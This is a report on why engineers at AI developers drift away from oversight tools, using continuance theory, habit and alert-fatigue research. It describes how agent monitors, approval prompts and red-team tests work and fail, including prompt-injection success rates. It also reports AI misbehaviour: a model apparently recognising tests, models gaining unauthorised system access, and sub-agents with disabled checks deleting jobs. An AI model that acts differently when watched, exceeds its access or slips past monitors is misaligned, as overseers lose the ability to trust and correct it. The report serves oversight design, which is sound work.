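# Why engineers stop using safety and oversight tools after adopting them

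## The tools, their users and what counts as stopping

Companies that develop advanced AI systems also use them for their own work, much of it through AI agents. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, writing and running code, editing files and starting jobs on a computing cluster. An agent with this access can do damage because it makes a mistake, because an outsider has tricked it, or because training has left it with aims its developers did not intend. Developers therefore give their staff oversight tools, software that helps people find, understand or stop dangerous behaviour by an AI system.

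A safety or oversight tool protects people only if its users keep reading what it shows and acting on it, even through months when nearly all of it is harmless. Researchers who study workplace software treat adopting a program and continuing to use it as separate questions, and call the second "continuance."

### Four kinds of tool

The tool that engineers encounter most often is the approval prompt, which requires a person to allow or refuse an agent's next action. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, shows one by default before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The engineer who set the task responds to the prompt.

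A monitoring alert is a message from a tool asking a person to look at something that may be wrong. It usually comes after the agent has acted, in what developers call offline monitoring. In the system Anthropic described in its February 2026 risk report, a supervisor model checked at least 10% of the code edits and shell commands that Claude Code made for more than 90% of employees. It produced about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed the common false alarms, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries along with about 20 full transcripts. By August the weekly number of cases for manual review had risen to about 50, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's next report. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that reviewers judge whether the activity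 is concerning and choose a response, which often means deciding how much effort to spend. Anthropic's staff may set up a task force for a major problem, and they are less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe.

A red-teaming dashboard records deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave and the results of those attempts. Developers seldom publish these dashboards, but Anthropic's announcement of the change to auto mode contains the kind of data one would show. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, wrote 72 scenarios that placed hostile instructions in material an agent would read, such as a web page. It ran each scenario ten times and reported success rates by model and permission setting. None of the 720 attempts worked against three Claude models running with an automated safety check, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. Apollo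 Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the same check. Anthropic's engineers strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that were new to them. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The users of such a dashboard are the engineers responsible for a safeguard and the managers who decide on its release. They use it to see which attacks still succeed against each version, decide what to fix and judge whether the fix has worked.

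Interpretability tools inspect the numerical activity inside a model that produces its text. Their users are mostly alignment researchers, who study whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the tools picked up internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, although its visible reasoning didn't mention this. A model may behave better in a test than in real use, so these signs should affect how much anyone trusts a good result. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it gives a new model wider internal use as an agent, and such signs could inform that deployment decision.

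Prompts and alerts appear whether or not people want them. People have to choose to open a dashboard or an interpretability tool, so its use can dwindle without anyone dismissing anything.

### Base rate, false positives, recall and precision

Four quantities describe how well a tool separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. People easily confuse precision with the false positive rate, but if danger is rare enough, a tool can have a low false positive rate and still produce almost nothing but false alarms.

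Real incidents can be extremely rare, even among the transcripts a monitoring tool flags. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its investigation searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. A Claude model then read those, and the search found the four incidents the company already knew about. If each incident were a single transcript, the base rate would be about one in 120 million, and the precision of the first scan about one in 2.3 million. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since one incident can span several transcripts, and Anthropic had deliberately made the scan broad. Even so, a person reading the flagged transcripts by hand could have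 spent a whole career without finding an incident.

Recall is harder to establish, because nobody has a list of the dangerous cases that every tool missed. Developers estimate it by making up attacks and counting how many the monitor catches. Anthropic's supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts built around subtle attacks. That figure covers only the first stage, and the company had not run the same test on the filter that comes next. GovAI objects that such a filter can discard a transcript that the monitor rightly flagged, and a tired reviewer can also discard one.

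### Three roles

An oversight tool at an AI developer usually has several users: an engineer whose work it checks, a reviewer who reads its output and a team that keeps it running. All three appear in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which deals partly with reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. Engineers own the environments they build. Automated monitors flag environments in which a model could cheat, human reviewers judge the flags, and separate teams are responsible for environment quality and the monitoring.

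A check takes an engineer's time, brings them little personal benefit, and sometimes conflicts with another duty. By February 2026, a fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the Claude Code supervisor. As an example of a reason, the company cited work with user data that required privacy protections the supervisor could not yet provide. That is a defensible reason to stop, and urging people to take safety more seriously would not remove it.

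Reviewers are more likely to struggle with the volume of flags and with doubts about whether the flags are right. In some cases, Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed flagged environments as false positives when the environments really were flawed, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers were still reviewing, but they had stopped believing some of the flags, which had much the same effect on those environments as not reviewing them.

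Maintainers can fall behind. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while its teams rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, the teams flagged more than 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks.

At an approval prompt, the engineer who wants the task finished is also the reviewer who is supposed to stop it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, "hated babysitting approval prompts", but the company had to weigh their impatience against security and legal concerns.

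### How use begins and how it ends

Adoption is when a person or team first installs or uses a tool. Continued use means that, after adoption, someone reads the tool's output and it can change what they do. Abandonment is the end of continued use, whether people remove the tool, ignore it or switch it off.

Nominal use looks like use in the records, but nobody considers the tool's output, as when someone approves a request without reading it. By these definitions it is a form of abandonment, and the hardest to spot, because careless and careful approvals look the same in the logs. Anthropic judged that its employees' review of commands was weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought the likely reason was that reviewers almost never find anything malicious, so they lower their guard. It also noted that employees often do skim or read the commands.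 The same person can probably switch between real and nominal use within an afternoon.

Abandonment takes several forms, and they call for different repairs.

**Removal** means that the tool no longer runs, whether or not anyone decided to turn it off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content blocked nothing in about 133 million exchanges by outside contractors who rate model answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces this to a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers had no flags to check.

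**Neglect** means that the tool runs but nobody reads its output. From outside, a neglected tool is hard to distinguish from one that was never installed. After the summer's incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, published a follow-up letter asking Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The letter does not establish neglect, but neglect usually begins when no specific person is responsible for reading a log.

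**Bypass** means that the tool stays in place but work goes around it. Claude Code has an option that disables every approval prompt, and an engineer can also approve whole classes of command in advance. Approving all test runs leaves most of the check intact, but approving every command removes it entirely. A bypass can also stay in effect after the person who chose it is no longer involved. In a case from Anthropic's August report, recounted by ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. No monitoring covered the sub-agents, so staff learned of them from the deletion.

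**Replacement** means that people stop using one tool because another now does its job. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model, which automatically approved the routine ones, about 90% of the total, and passed sensitive ones to a human through Slack. Approval prompts are meant to stop dangerous actions, and a person who sees only the sensitive tenth of requests may well stop more of them than a person who clicks through every request. Counting human approvals would have shown only a collapse in use.

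Whether a replacement is an improvement depends on its recall, whether it covers the same actions as the old tool, and whether someone can still intervene when it flags an action. If an automated check is adequate on all three, replacing the old prompt with it is harmless or beneficial. But once engineers stop looking at routine actions, a fault in the check may go unnoticed, so safety depends more on the team that maintains it.

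### How good the evidence is

There is little direct evidence on how staff at AI developers use these tools over time. As far as GovAI could find, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring of internal agents. The companies mostly release counts of flags, coverage and test results at a given date. At Anthropic, the number of cases for manual review rose from about 20 to about 50 a week, which shows a larger workload but not how closely anyone read the cases.

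There is much more research on the wider industry. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed empirical studies of "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency and privacy as well as safety. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer-science databases and then some from other disciplines, and followed citations until they found no new relevant papers. Their cut-off was August 2025. They included only studies that involved people working in industry, which excluded papers that built or tested a tool without studying practitioners.

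Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some using more than one method. The interview studies had 27 participants on average. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at their own work and questions them about it, and two ran controlled experiments.

This balance of methods suits the study of adoption. An interviewer who asks a data scientist whether the team uses a fairness toolkit can learn that the team has one, but little about whether anybody opened the latest results or changed a model because of them. People who have drifted into nominal use may not know it or may not want to admit it. Deng and colleagues report that more practitioners use such toolkits than in earlier years, but they are largely comparing different people in different studies. Reported use could rise even if every team dropped its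 toolkit within a year, as long as enough new teams adopted one. One researcher in the collection interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, but the result given in the review is about how seriously people took AI ethics, not which tools they had kept.

To show continued use, researchers would have to follow the same people for months after adoption, or give comparable groups different versions of a tool and see who still acts on its output. Deng and colleagues call for more long-term and ethnographic research but acknowledge that access to practitioners is a serious obstacle. They also found that most existing studies concern predictive or traditional machine learning, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places future studies should examine. A data scientist who runs a fairness test before a launch has a different job from an engineer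 with several agents waiting for approval, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

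## How expectations, satisfaction and habit shape continued use

The most influential account of why people keep using software comes from marketing research. In 1980 Richard Oliver proposed that buyers compare a product with what they expected of it, and that this comparison shapes their satisfaction and their willingness to buy again. Anol Bhattacherjee applied the idea to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001). He argued that deciding whether to keep using a program resembles deciding whether to buy a product again, because both decisions follow an earlier one, depend on the first experience and can reverse the original choice.

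The participants in this research were mostly bank customers, students, users of government websites and office staff. None of them was overseeing an AI system, so all of the evidence is indirect, and parts of it apply poorly to oversight tools.

### From expectation to intention

A customer who signs up for online banking might expect it to save her trips to the branch. After using the service for a while, she compares it with what she expected. Bhattacherjee uses the term "confirmation" for her perception of how well the service's performance matches her expectation. Confirmation is high if the service meets or exceeds her expectation, and low if it falls short.

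Confirmation affects perceived usefulness, meaning the benefits she now expects from using the service, and satisfaction, meaning how she feels about using it. Usefulness also adds to satisfaction. Satisfaction and usefulness then determine her intention to continue. Bhattacherjee's five hypotheses take these links one at a time:

1. More satisfied users have a stronger intention to continue.
2. Users whose expectations the service confirms are more satisfied.
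3. Users who find the service more useful are more satisfied.
4. Users who find the service more useful have a stronger intention to continue.
5. Users whose expectations the service confirms find it more useful.

Bhattacherjee measured all of this after people had begun using the service. He relied on their own judgment of whether it had met their expectations, and did not record those expectations beforehand.

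In the late 1990s, a bank posted a paper questionnaire with its monthly statements to 1,000 randomly chosen users of its website. Only 122 replied. Their answers supported all five of the study's hypotheses, and satisfaction and usefulness together explained 41% of the variation in their intention to keep using the site. Vedadi and Warkentin (2016), in *Continuance Intention on Using Mobile Banking Applications*, repeated the study and compared their results with the original ones.

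A path coefficient measures the strength of each link. It is the change in one variable, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in another while the model's other causes stay constant. The coefficient was 0.525 from confirmation to usefulness and 0.227 from usefulness to satisfaction, the weakest of the five links. The effect of confirmation on satisfaction by way of usefulness is the product of the two, about 0.12. The direct effect was larger than 0.227, so disappointment made customers unhappy mostly directly, and only slightly by making the service seem less useful. Satisfaction also influenced the intention to continue more than usefulness did, according to Newcastle University's overview of the theory.

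The sample is a weakness because everyone who received the form was still using the website. This excluded customers who had tried online banking and given it up, whose behavior is the most important for a theory of continued use to explain. Satisfied customers may also have been more willing to fill in the form.

### Later tests of the model

Vedadi and Warkentin surveyed business students who used the mobile apps of several American banks. They found support for all five hypotheses and explained 67% of the variation in intention. The two coefficients above were 0.607 and 0.252, close to the originals. They had 396 replies but analysed only 256, after dropping students who failed an attention check, gave patterned answers or were among 71 statistical outliers. Removing so many outliers can make relationships look more consistent than they are.

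*A Replication of the Post-Acceptance Model in the Context of E-Learning*, which tested the model in an organisation, agreed less closely with the original. It found that usefulness played no important role in people's intention to continue. This matters for oversight tools because people also use them at work.

*The Role of Confirmation in IS Continuance Theory* (Laugesen, 2012), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, is the broadest check. It found that confirmation had an average correlation of 0.639 with satisfaction, 0.585 with usefulness and 0.598 with the intention to continue. These are large effects for survey research, but questionnaires that ask the same person about everything at one sitting tend to inflate correlations, because someone who feels good about a program will mark every answer a little higher.

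Laugesen then split the studies by type of software. The correlation between confirmation and intention was 0.721 for educational systems, 0.590 for personal ones and 0.482 for corporate ones. The corporate results also varied widely, with a credibility interval (the range in which the true effect should lie in most settings) from −0.141 to 1.00. In some workplaces, then, confirmed expectations may be unrelated to whether people intend to keep using the software. Laugesen's explanation is that workers often cannot choose which system they use, and that pressure from colleagues matters more.

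Even so, the model can work in an office. Hsieh and Wang (2007) tested it at a large manufacturer that had used enterprise resource planning software, which handles company-wide records such as orders and stock, for more than two years. All the links in the model held. They studied whether employees used more of the software's features to support their tasks, which is closer to real engagement than logging in.

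### The size of a disappointment

In Bhattacherjee's model, a bigger shortfall simply means less confirmation. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2014), in *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research*, compared six accounts of how expectation and experience combine:

| Account | How people judge a program |
|---|---|
| Assimilation | They pull their judgement towards what they expected |
| Contrast | They exaggerate any gap between expectation and experience |
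| Generalized negativity | They dislike any mismatch, even a pleasant one |
| Assimilation-contrast | They absorb a small gap and exaggerate a large one |
| Experiences only | What they expected makes no difference |
| Expectations only | What they experienced makes no difference |

The study collected data from 1,113 people at two points in time. It used polynomial modelling, which enters expectation and experience into the equation separately, along with terms such as their squares and their product. Subtracting expectation from experience would have lost information, because an expectation of 2 and an experience of 1 would count the same as an expectation of 7 and an experience of 6. The assimilation-contrast model best explained intention, use and satisfaction.

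The same team's *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* combined this account with prospect theory, in which people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Both the size and the direction of the gap between expectation and experience therefore matter. A modest exaggeration about a new tool may do little harm, because users adjust their impressions to match what they were told, but a large one may leave them thinking worse of the tool than its performance deserves.

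### Effort, other people and trust

People may stop using a program that has met all their expectations if it is hard to use or nobody supports it. In *Extending the two-stage information systems continuance model*, Venkatesh, Thong and colleagues (2011) added four influences alongside usefulness: effort, other people's views, available help and resources, and trust. They followed 3,159 Hong Kong citizens as they used two electronic government services and measured their beliefs both before and after use, which Bhattacherjee had not done. The results generally supported the expanded model.

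All four additions apply to oversight tools. The tools can take effort to use, since an engineer may have to read a long transcript to understand one alert. Colleagues' habits influence whether developers use security tools. The Anthropic employees who opted out of monitoring over privacy protections had a resource problem that had little to do with satisfaction. For Hong Kong citizens, trust meant confidence in a system that handled personal information, but an engineer also has to trust that a flag is right.

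Bhattacherjee, Perols and Sanford studied staff using a document management system at a Ukrainian government agency. They linked people's confidence in their own computer skills to whether they intended to keep using the system, and the resources available to them to whether they actually did. By this account, an engineer who intends to check a dashboard may still not do it because she lacks access to the data behind it.

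### When use becomes a habit

Someone who has used a program every day for a year doesn't decide each morning whether to continue. In *How Habit Limits the Predictive Power of Intentions*, Limayem and colleagues (2007) defined habit as the extent to which people use a system automatically because of learning, and proposed that the stronger the habit, the less people's intentions predict what they do.

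University of Arkansas' *Habit Plays Major Role in Continued Use of Information Technology, Study Finds* describes a test of whether habit weakens the link between intention and use. The participants were business students in Hong Kong who used the web by choice. The first questionnaire was filled in by 553 students, and 227 completed all three rounds, in weeks 10, 11 and 13. Habit did weaken the link. Satisfied students formed stronger habits, as did those who used the web often and for many purposes.

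For *The Role of Habit in Information Systems Continuance*, Cheung and Limayem (2005) recruited 495 first-year students who had never used Blackboard, a website for course materials. They trained the students and surveyed them four times over a semester. Between the two later periods, the effect of intention on use fell from 0.27 to 0.12, while the coefficient for how much habit dampened that effect strengthened from −0.14 to −0.32. In the last period, intention would still have had an effect of roughly 0.4 for a student whose habit was one standard deviation weaker than average, and practically none for a student with a strong habit. These estimates are imprecise, with the fall in the effect of intention about as large as its margin of error, and the students reported their own use.

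Habit is both useful and dangerous in an oversight tool. It could keep an engineer opening a dashboard through months when nothing happens, after her enthusiasm has gone. But people do habitual things without thinking, and an engineer who approves requests out of habit has slipped into nominal use. The University of Arkansas notes that habitual use tends to be efficient and less prone to error in work such as order entry and payroll. Cases in those jobs are much alike, whereas an overseer is looking for the case that differs. She can safely open the tool out of habit, but she needs to think about what it shows.

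Existing habits can also interfere with the use of a new tool. Polites and Karahanna (2013) point out that companies often introduce a system that only partly replaces an old one, so people carry over their old routines. An engineer with a settled way of launching agents has to interrupt it to add a safety check, and she may not do so even if she is satisfied with the check.

### Stopping as a separate subject

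In Bhattacherjee's model, the same factors explain why people continue and why they stop: low satisfaction and low usefulness weaken their intention to keep using a tool. *Inhibitors and Enablers as Dual Factor Concepts in Technology Usage* (Cenfetelli, 2004) argues that some perceptions discourage use, but their absence doesn't encourage it. An engineer may abandon a monitor because it slows her computer, but she wouldn't adopt one just because it doesn't. If Cenfetelli is right, a company that surveys staff only about a tool's benefits may not learn why they are about to stop using it, and improving those benefits may not fix the problem.

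Soliman and Rinta-Kahila (2020), in *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance*, reviewed 55 studies, published between 1991 and 2017, about people who stopped using information systems. They found that researchers had used the word "discontinuance" for dropping a program soon after adopting it, quitting after years, switching to a competitor, taking a break and merely using it less. They sort the behaviour into five forms: rejection, regressive discontinuance, quitting, temporary discontinuance and replacement.

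How long an engineer used a tool before stopping suggests why she stopped. An engineer who drops a tool in the first two weeks has probably found it slow, confusing, or very different from what she had been told. One who quits after two years has had time to get past those problems, and is more likely to have stopped because the tool had gone a long time without catching anything. Temporary stopping deserves more attention from AI developers than it might get elsewhere. An engineer who turns off a check to meet a deadline may intend to turn it back on, but the tool may not remind her.

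None of the five forms covers nominal use, which most studies of continued use would count as a success.

### Where oversight tools depart from the theory

Most of this research measures what people say they intend to do. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu, in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, surveyed 1,512 users of mobile internet services, then asked four months later about their actual use. Their model, which included habit, explained 74% of the variation in intention but only 52% of the variation in use. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila cite a meta-analysis that found intention to be a poor substitute for actual use. The gap may be wider for safety tools. Newcastle University notes that people in organisations may hide their real expectations because they worry about what managers or peers will think. Few employees of a company that advertises its commitment to safety would want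 to say in a survey that they plan to ignore its monitor.

The theory also assumes that people are free to stop. Vedadi and Warkentin restrict their own conclusions, and Bhattacherjee's, to voluntary use. The theory therefore fits red-teaming dashboards and interpretability tools better than approval prompts, which appear by default. Reviewers whose job is to read alerts have even less freedom to stop. Satisfaction still matters when use is compulsory, because a dissatisfied engineer who isn't allowed to switch a tool off can still stop reading its output. *Modeling Citizen Satisfaction with Mandatory Adoption of an E-Government Technology*, by Chan, Thong and colleagues, treats satisfaction as an outcome in its own right, using surveys of 1,179 Hong Kong citizens before and after the government issued them a compulsory smart card.

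The assumption that users feel the benefit themselves is the hardest to carry over to oversight tools. A bank customer knows when she has paid a bill without leaving home. An oversight tool's benefit is often that it prevented something, such as a deleted database or a leaked password, but nobody can be sure the harm would have happened without it. Much of the benefit also goes to other people, such as colleagues whose jobs keep running, customers whose data stays private, or the public. Even a correct warning may feel like an interruption to the engineer, because it stops a task she wanted to finish.

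How well the theory fits therefore depends on the user's role. An alignment researcher who finds something odd inside a model can publish the finding or act on it, so her experience with an interpretability tool resembles the bank customer's. For an engineer with a monitor checking her agent's work, the theory is better at predicting dissatisfaction than at explaining what would keep her reading the monitor's output.

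### A year without a catch

Suppose a tool catches a real problem once in every 500 uses on average, and an engineer uses it once a day on 230 working days a year. Each use has a 499 in 500 chance of catching nothing. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance that she sees no catch all year is

(499/500)²³⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Among 100 such engineers, about 63 would see the tool catch no real problems in the year, 29 would see it catch one, and 8 would see it catch two or more. That adds up to about 46 real problems caught. The company would have good reason to think the tool a success, even though most of its users would never have seen it work.

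One of the 63 adopted the tool expecting it to find problems, and in a year it has found none of hers, so her confirmation, in the terms of Bhattacherjee's model, is low. If the year has lowered it by one standard deviation, and if the coefficient from the bank survey applies to her, the model predicts that her view of the tool's usefulness will fall by about half a standard deviation. It predicts that her satisfaction will fall too, mostly from the disappointment itself, and that her intention to continue will fall with both. Meanwhile, she has felt every day the time the tool takes, which at two minutes a use adds up to nearly eight hours over the year.

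She would be reading too much into her own experience. If she had started out thinking it equally likely that the tool worked as described or caught nothing at all, a year without a catch should raise her estimate that it is useless only from 50% to about 61%. A useless tool would certainly have caught nothing in that time, but a working one also had a 63% chance of catching nothing.

If all 63 stopped using the tool, they would miss about 29 of the 46 problems it would be expected to catch among all 100 engineers in the second year. Their luck in the first year doesn't make them less likely to run into problems in the second. Daily use might have become a habit by then, so some of them might keep using the tool, though perhaps without paying much attention.

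Overselling makes each step worse. Suppose a manager launches the tool by telling engineers to expect a catch about once a month. After three months, 89% of them will have seen nothing. If the manager's figure were true, the chance of an engineer seeing nothing would be only about 5% by then, and less than one in 200,000 by the end of the year. An engineer who has seen nothing therefore has good reason to reject the claim, and she might easily reject the tool with it. On the assimilation-contrast account, the gap between the claim and her experience is also large enough that she would exaggerate it rather than explain it away.

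A manager can oversell a tool without saying anything false. An engineer who hears that Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of a set of synthetic transcripts may expect it to catch something soon, unless someone also tells her how rare real danger is.

If the manager had instead told the engineers that about two in three of them would see nothing in the first year, a quiet year would have confirmed their expectations. The model predicts that they would then be less disappointed and more inclined to keep using the tool. It does not predict enthusiasm, because perceived usefulness also affects intention, and an engineer who expects to see no benefit may still rate the tool as useless to her. Some might decline to adopt it at all, which the model does not cover because it starts after adoption. Accurate expectations would help most with engineers who count a colleague's catch as a benefit of the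 tool. The standard theory does little to explain how people come to do that, because it focuses on what users gain for themselves.

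## How false alarms and workload wear down the response to alerts

Engineers may lose interest in a tool that catches nothing all year. People who review monitoring alerts can also become less responsive when a tool flags something every day and nearly all of it is harmless. This decline in response as alerts accumulate, especially unhelpful ones, is called alert fatigue. Most research on it comes from hospitals and from security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for intruders, so AI developers have to judge how well the findings apply to their own work.

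### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer's staff run 20,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 0.05%. A monitor with a recall of 90% flags 9 of the 10. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 200 of the 19,990 harmless sessions. Reviewers receive about 209 alerts, of which 9 are real, so the precision is about 4%. At five minutes per alert, they need about 17 hours to read them all, more than two people can do in a working day.

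The same calculation works for any tool. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the monitor correctly flags a share rb of all sessions and wrongly flags a share f(1 − b). Therefore

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

With the base rate and recall unchanged, a lower false positive rate makes a large difference:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Daily review time |
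|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 4% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 20 | 31% | 2.4 hours |
| 0.01% | 2 | 82% | 55 minutes |

Better recall barely improves precision. Even a monitor that caught all 10 dangerous sessions would have a precision below 5% if its false positive rate were 1%. Precision also falls as agents get safer. If only one session a day were dangerous, it would drop below 0.5%. A developer that makes its agents safer will therefore find the monitor's alerts less and less worth reading, although the monitor hasn't changed.

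Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about intrusion detection systems, which raise alarms about possible attacks on a network. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still lists low base rates among the main causes of alert fatigue. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), Axelsson put the limit of what people can tolerate at about one false alarm for every real one. To stay within that limit in the example above, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one harmless session in 2,200.

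A developer can usually lower the false positive rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor then misses more of the dangerous sessions. Designers of safety alarms mostly make the opposite choice. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they set the threshold very low because they want to miss as few critical events as possible. This is sensible if a false alarm only takes someone a few minutes to dismiss, but the false alarm may also affect how that person treats the next one.

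### Distrust, matching and overload

The best-known explanation of alert fatigue is the cry-wolf effect. People who have seen many false alarms trust the system less, so they respond more slowly and less often, even when an alarm is real. If this explanation is right, their responses can stay poor after the false alarms stop, because trust takes time to recover.

Another explanation is that people respond to an alarm about as often as they think it is correct. Layman and Roden describe experiments by Bliss and others in which researchers told participants that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the participants complied at roughly those rates. Even a new reviewer who isn't yet tired or let down by false alarms could respond this way if a colleague told her how often the alerts were right.

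Matching the share of alerts investigated to the share that are real is a poor strategy when the alerts look alike. Reviewers who investigated a random 4% of the 209 alerts would find about 0.4 of the 9 dangerous sessions the monitor flagged each day. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, they would investigate 31% of the alerts and find nearly 3. Layman and Roden add that when people can't check whether an alarm is right, they tend to obey every alarm or ignore them all, because either is quicker than deciding about each one.

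Overload occurs when people receive more alerts than they have time or attention to consider. It should reduce their response even if every alert is real. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each extra message per week cut the odds that recipients would remember a message's content by 41%. Some researchers also point to desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert as they get used to seeing it.

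Overload, distrust and desensitisation can occur together, but they need different fixes. Adding reviewers would reduce overload but not distrust. Redesigning the alerts might reduce desensitisation, but not for long if the alerts were still wrong.

### Trusting the silence

Researchers use "compliance" for responding when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for treating its silence as a sign that all is well. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends the terms because they describe what people do without assuming that trust is the reason.

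An engineer may comply too little and rely too much, dismissing every alert while assuming that any session without one is safe. In the worked example, 19,791 sessions a day produce no alert and only one of them is dangerous, so her assumption is almost always right, and she is unlikely to learn from experience that it can be wrong. If she checked ten unflagged sessions every day, she would find a dangerous one about once every 2,000 days.

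Ignoring warnings can have a benefit. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a driving-simulator study in which people who had learned to ignore a warning system suffered less when it missed a hazard, because they weren't depending on it. An approval prompt on every action tests only whether engineers heed the prompts. An automated check that approves routine actions, like the prototype at Nuro, also requires engineers to trust it when it raises no alert.

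### Evidence from the laboratory

Layman and Roden tested whether false alarms make people worse at judging alarms. They recruited 52 people at a university, mainly through computing mailing lists and security courses, and asked them to act as junior analysts. Each alarm concerned an account that had logged in from two cities in less time than the journey seemed to require, and participants decided whether to escalate it to a senior analyst. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their decisions were right.

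The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its escalations had a median precision of 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the other group. But it caught about as many of the real alarms, with a median of 86% compared with 83%.

Most of the fall in precision comes from the higher proportion of false alarms, although Layman and Roden suggest that people had seen too few real alarms to learn what they looked like, or were escalating doubtful ones to be safe. The medians for the first group imply that a typical participant wrongly escalated about a fifth of the false alarms. Someone equally skilled who faced 43 false alarms and 7 real ones would have had a precision of about 0.39. Both groups judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly. The clearest change in behaviour was that people slowed down rather than clicking through alarms.

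An hour is too short to reproduce months of disappointment, so the experiment provides little evidence about the cry-wolf effect. Real alarms may also have been too common to produce it. Layman and Roden point to an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails grew rarer, but the effect appeared only when 99% of cases were harmless. In the worked example, a 1% false positive rate makes about 96% of alerts false, which is between the levels in the two experiments.

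People do not always match how often they respond to an alarm's reliability. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds at both high and low reliability, and the paper cites other simulator studies in which compliance hardly varied with the rate of false alarms.

### What hospital overrides show

A doctor who sees a drug alert while writing a prescription is much like an engineer at an approval prompt. Both want to finish a task, and both often have information about the case that the software lacks. The comparison is weaker for deliberate attacks because, unlike a drug interaction, an attack may be designed to look harmless.

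Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a higher rate for all medication alerts in one set of records, where staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 alerts they saw in 2023.

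A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. A doctor may read a warning carefully and override it because her patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Across the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

Researchers also rarely define fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition. It used the number of alerts, which may cause fatigue but doesn't measure how people respond. Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue is the problem, clinicians would override every type of alert at similar rates. If they override some types much more than others, they are still choosing between them, though perhaps badly.

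Hospital staff often appear to choose which alerts to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* found that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 0.99%. Doctors presumably had little freedom to ignore the mandatory alerts. But they could ignore both warnings and reminders, and overload alone would not explain why they ignored reminders so much more often.

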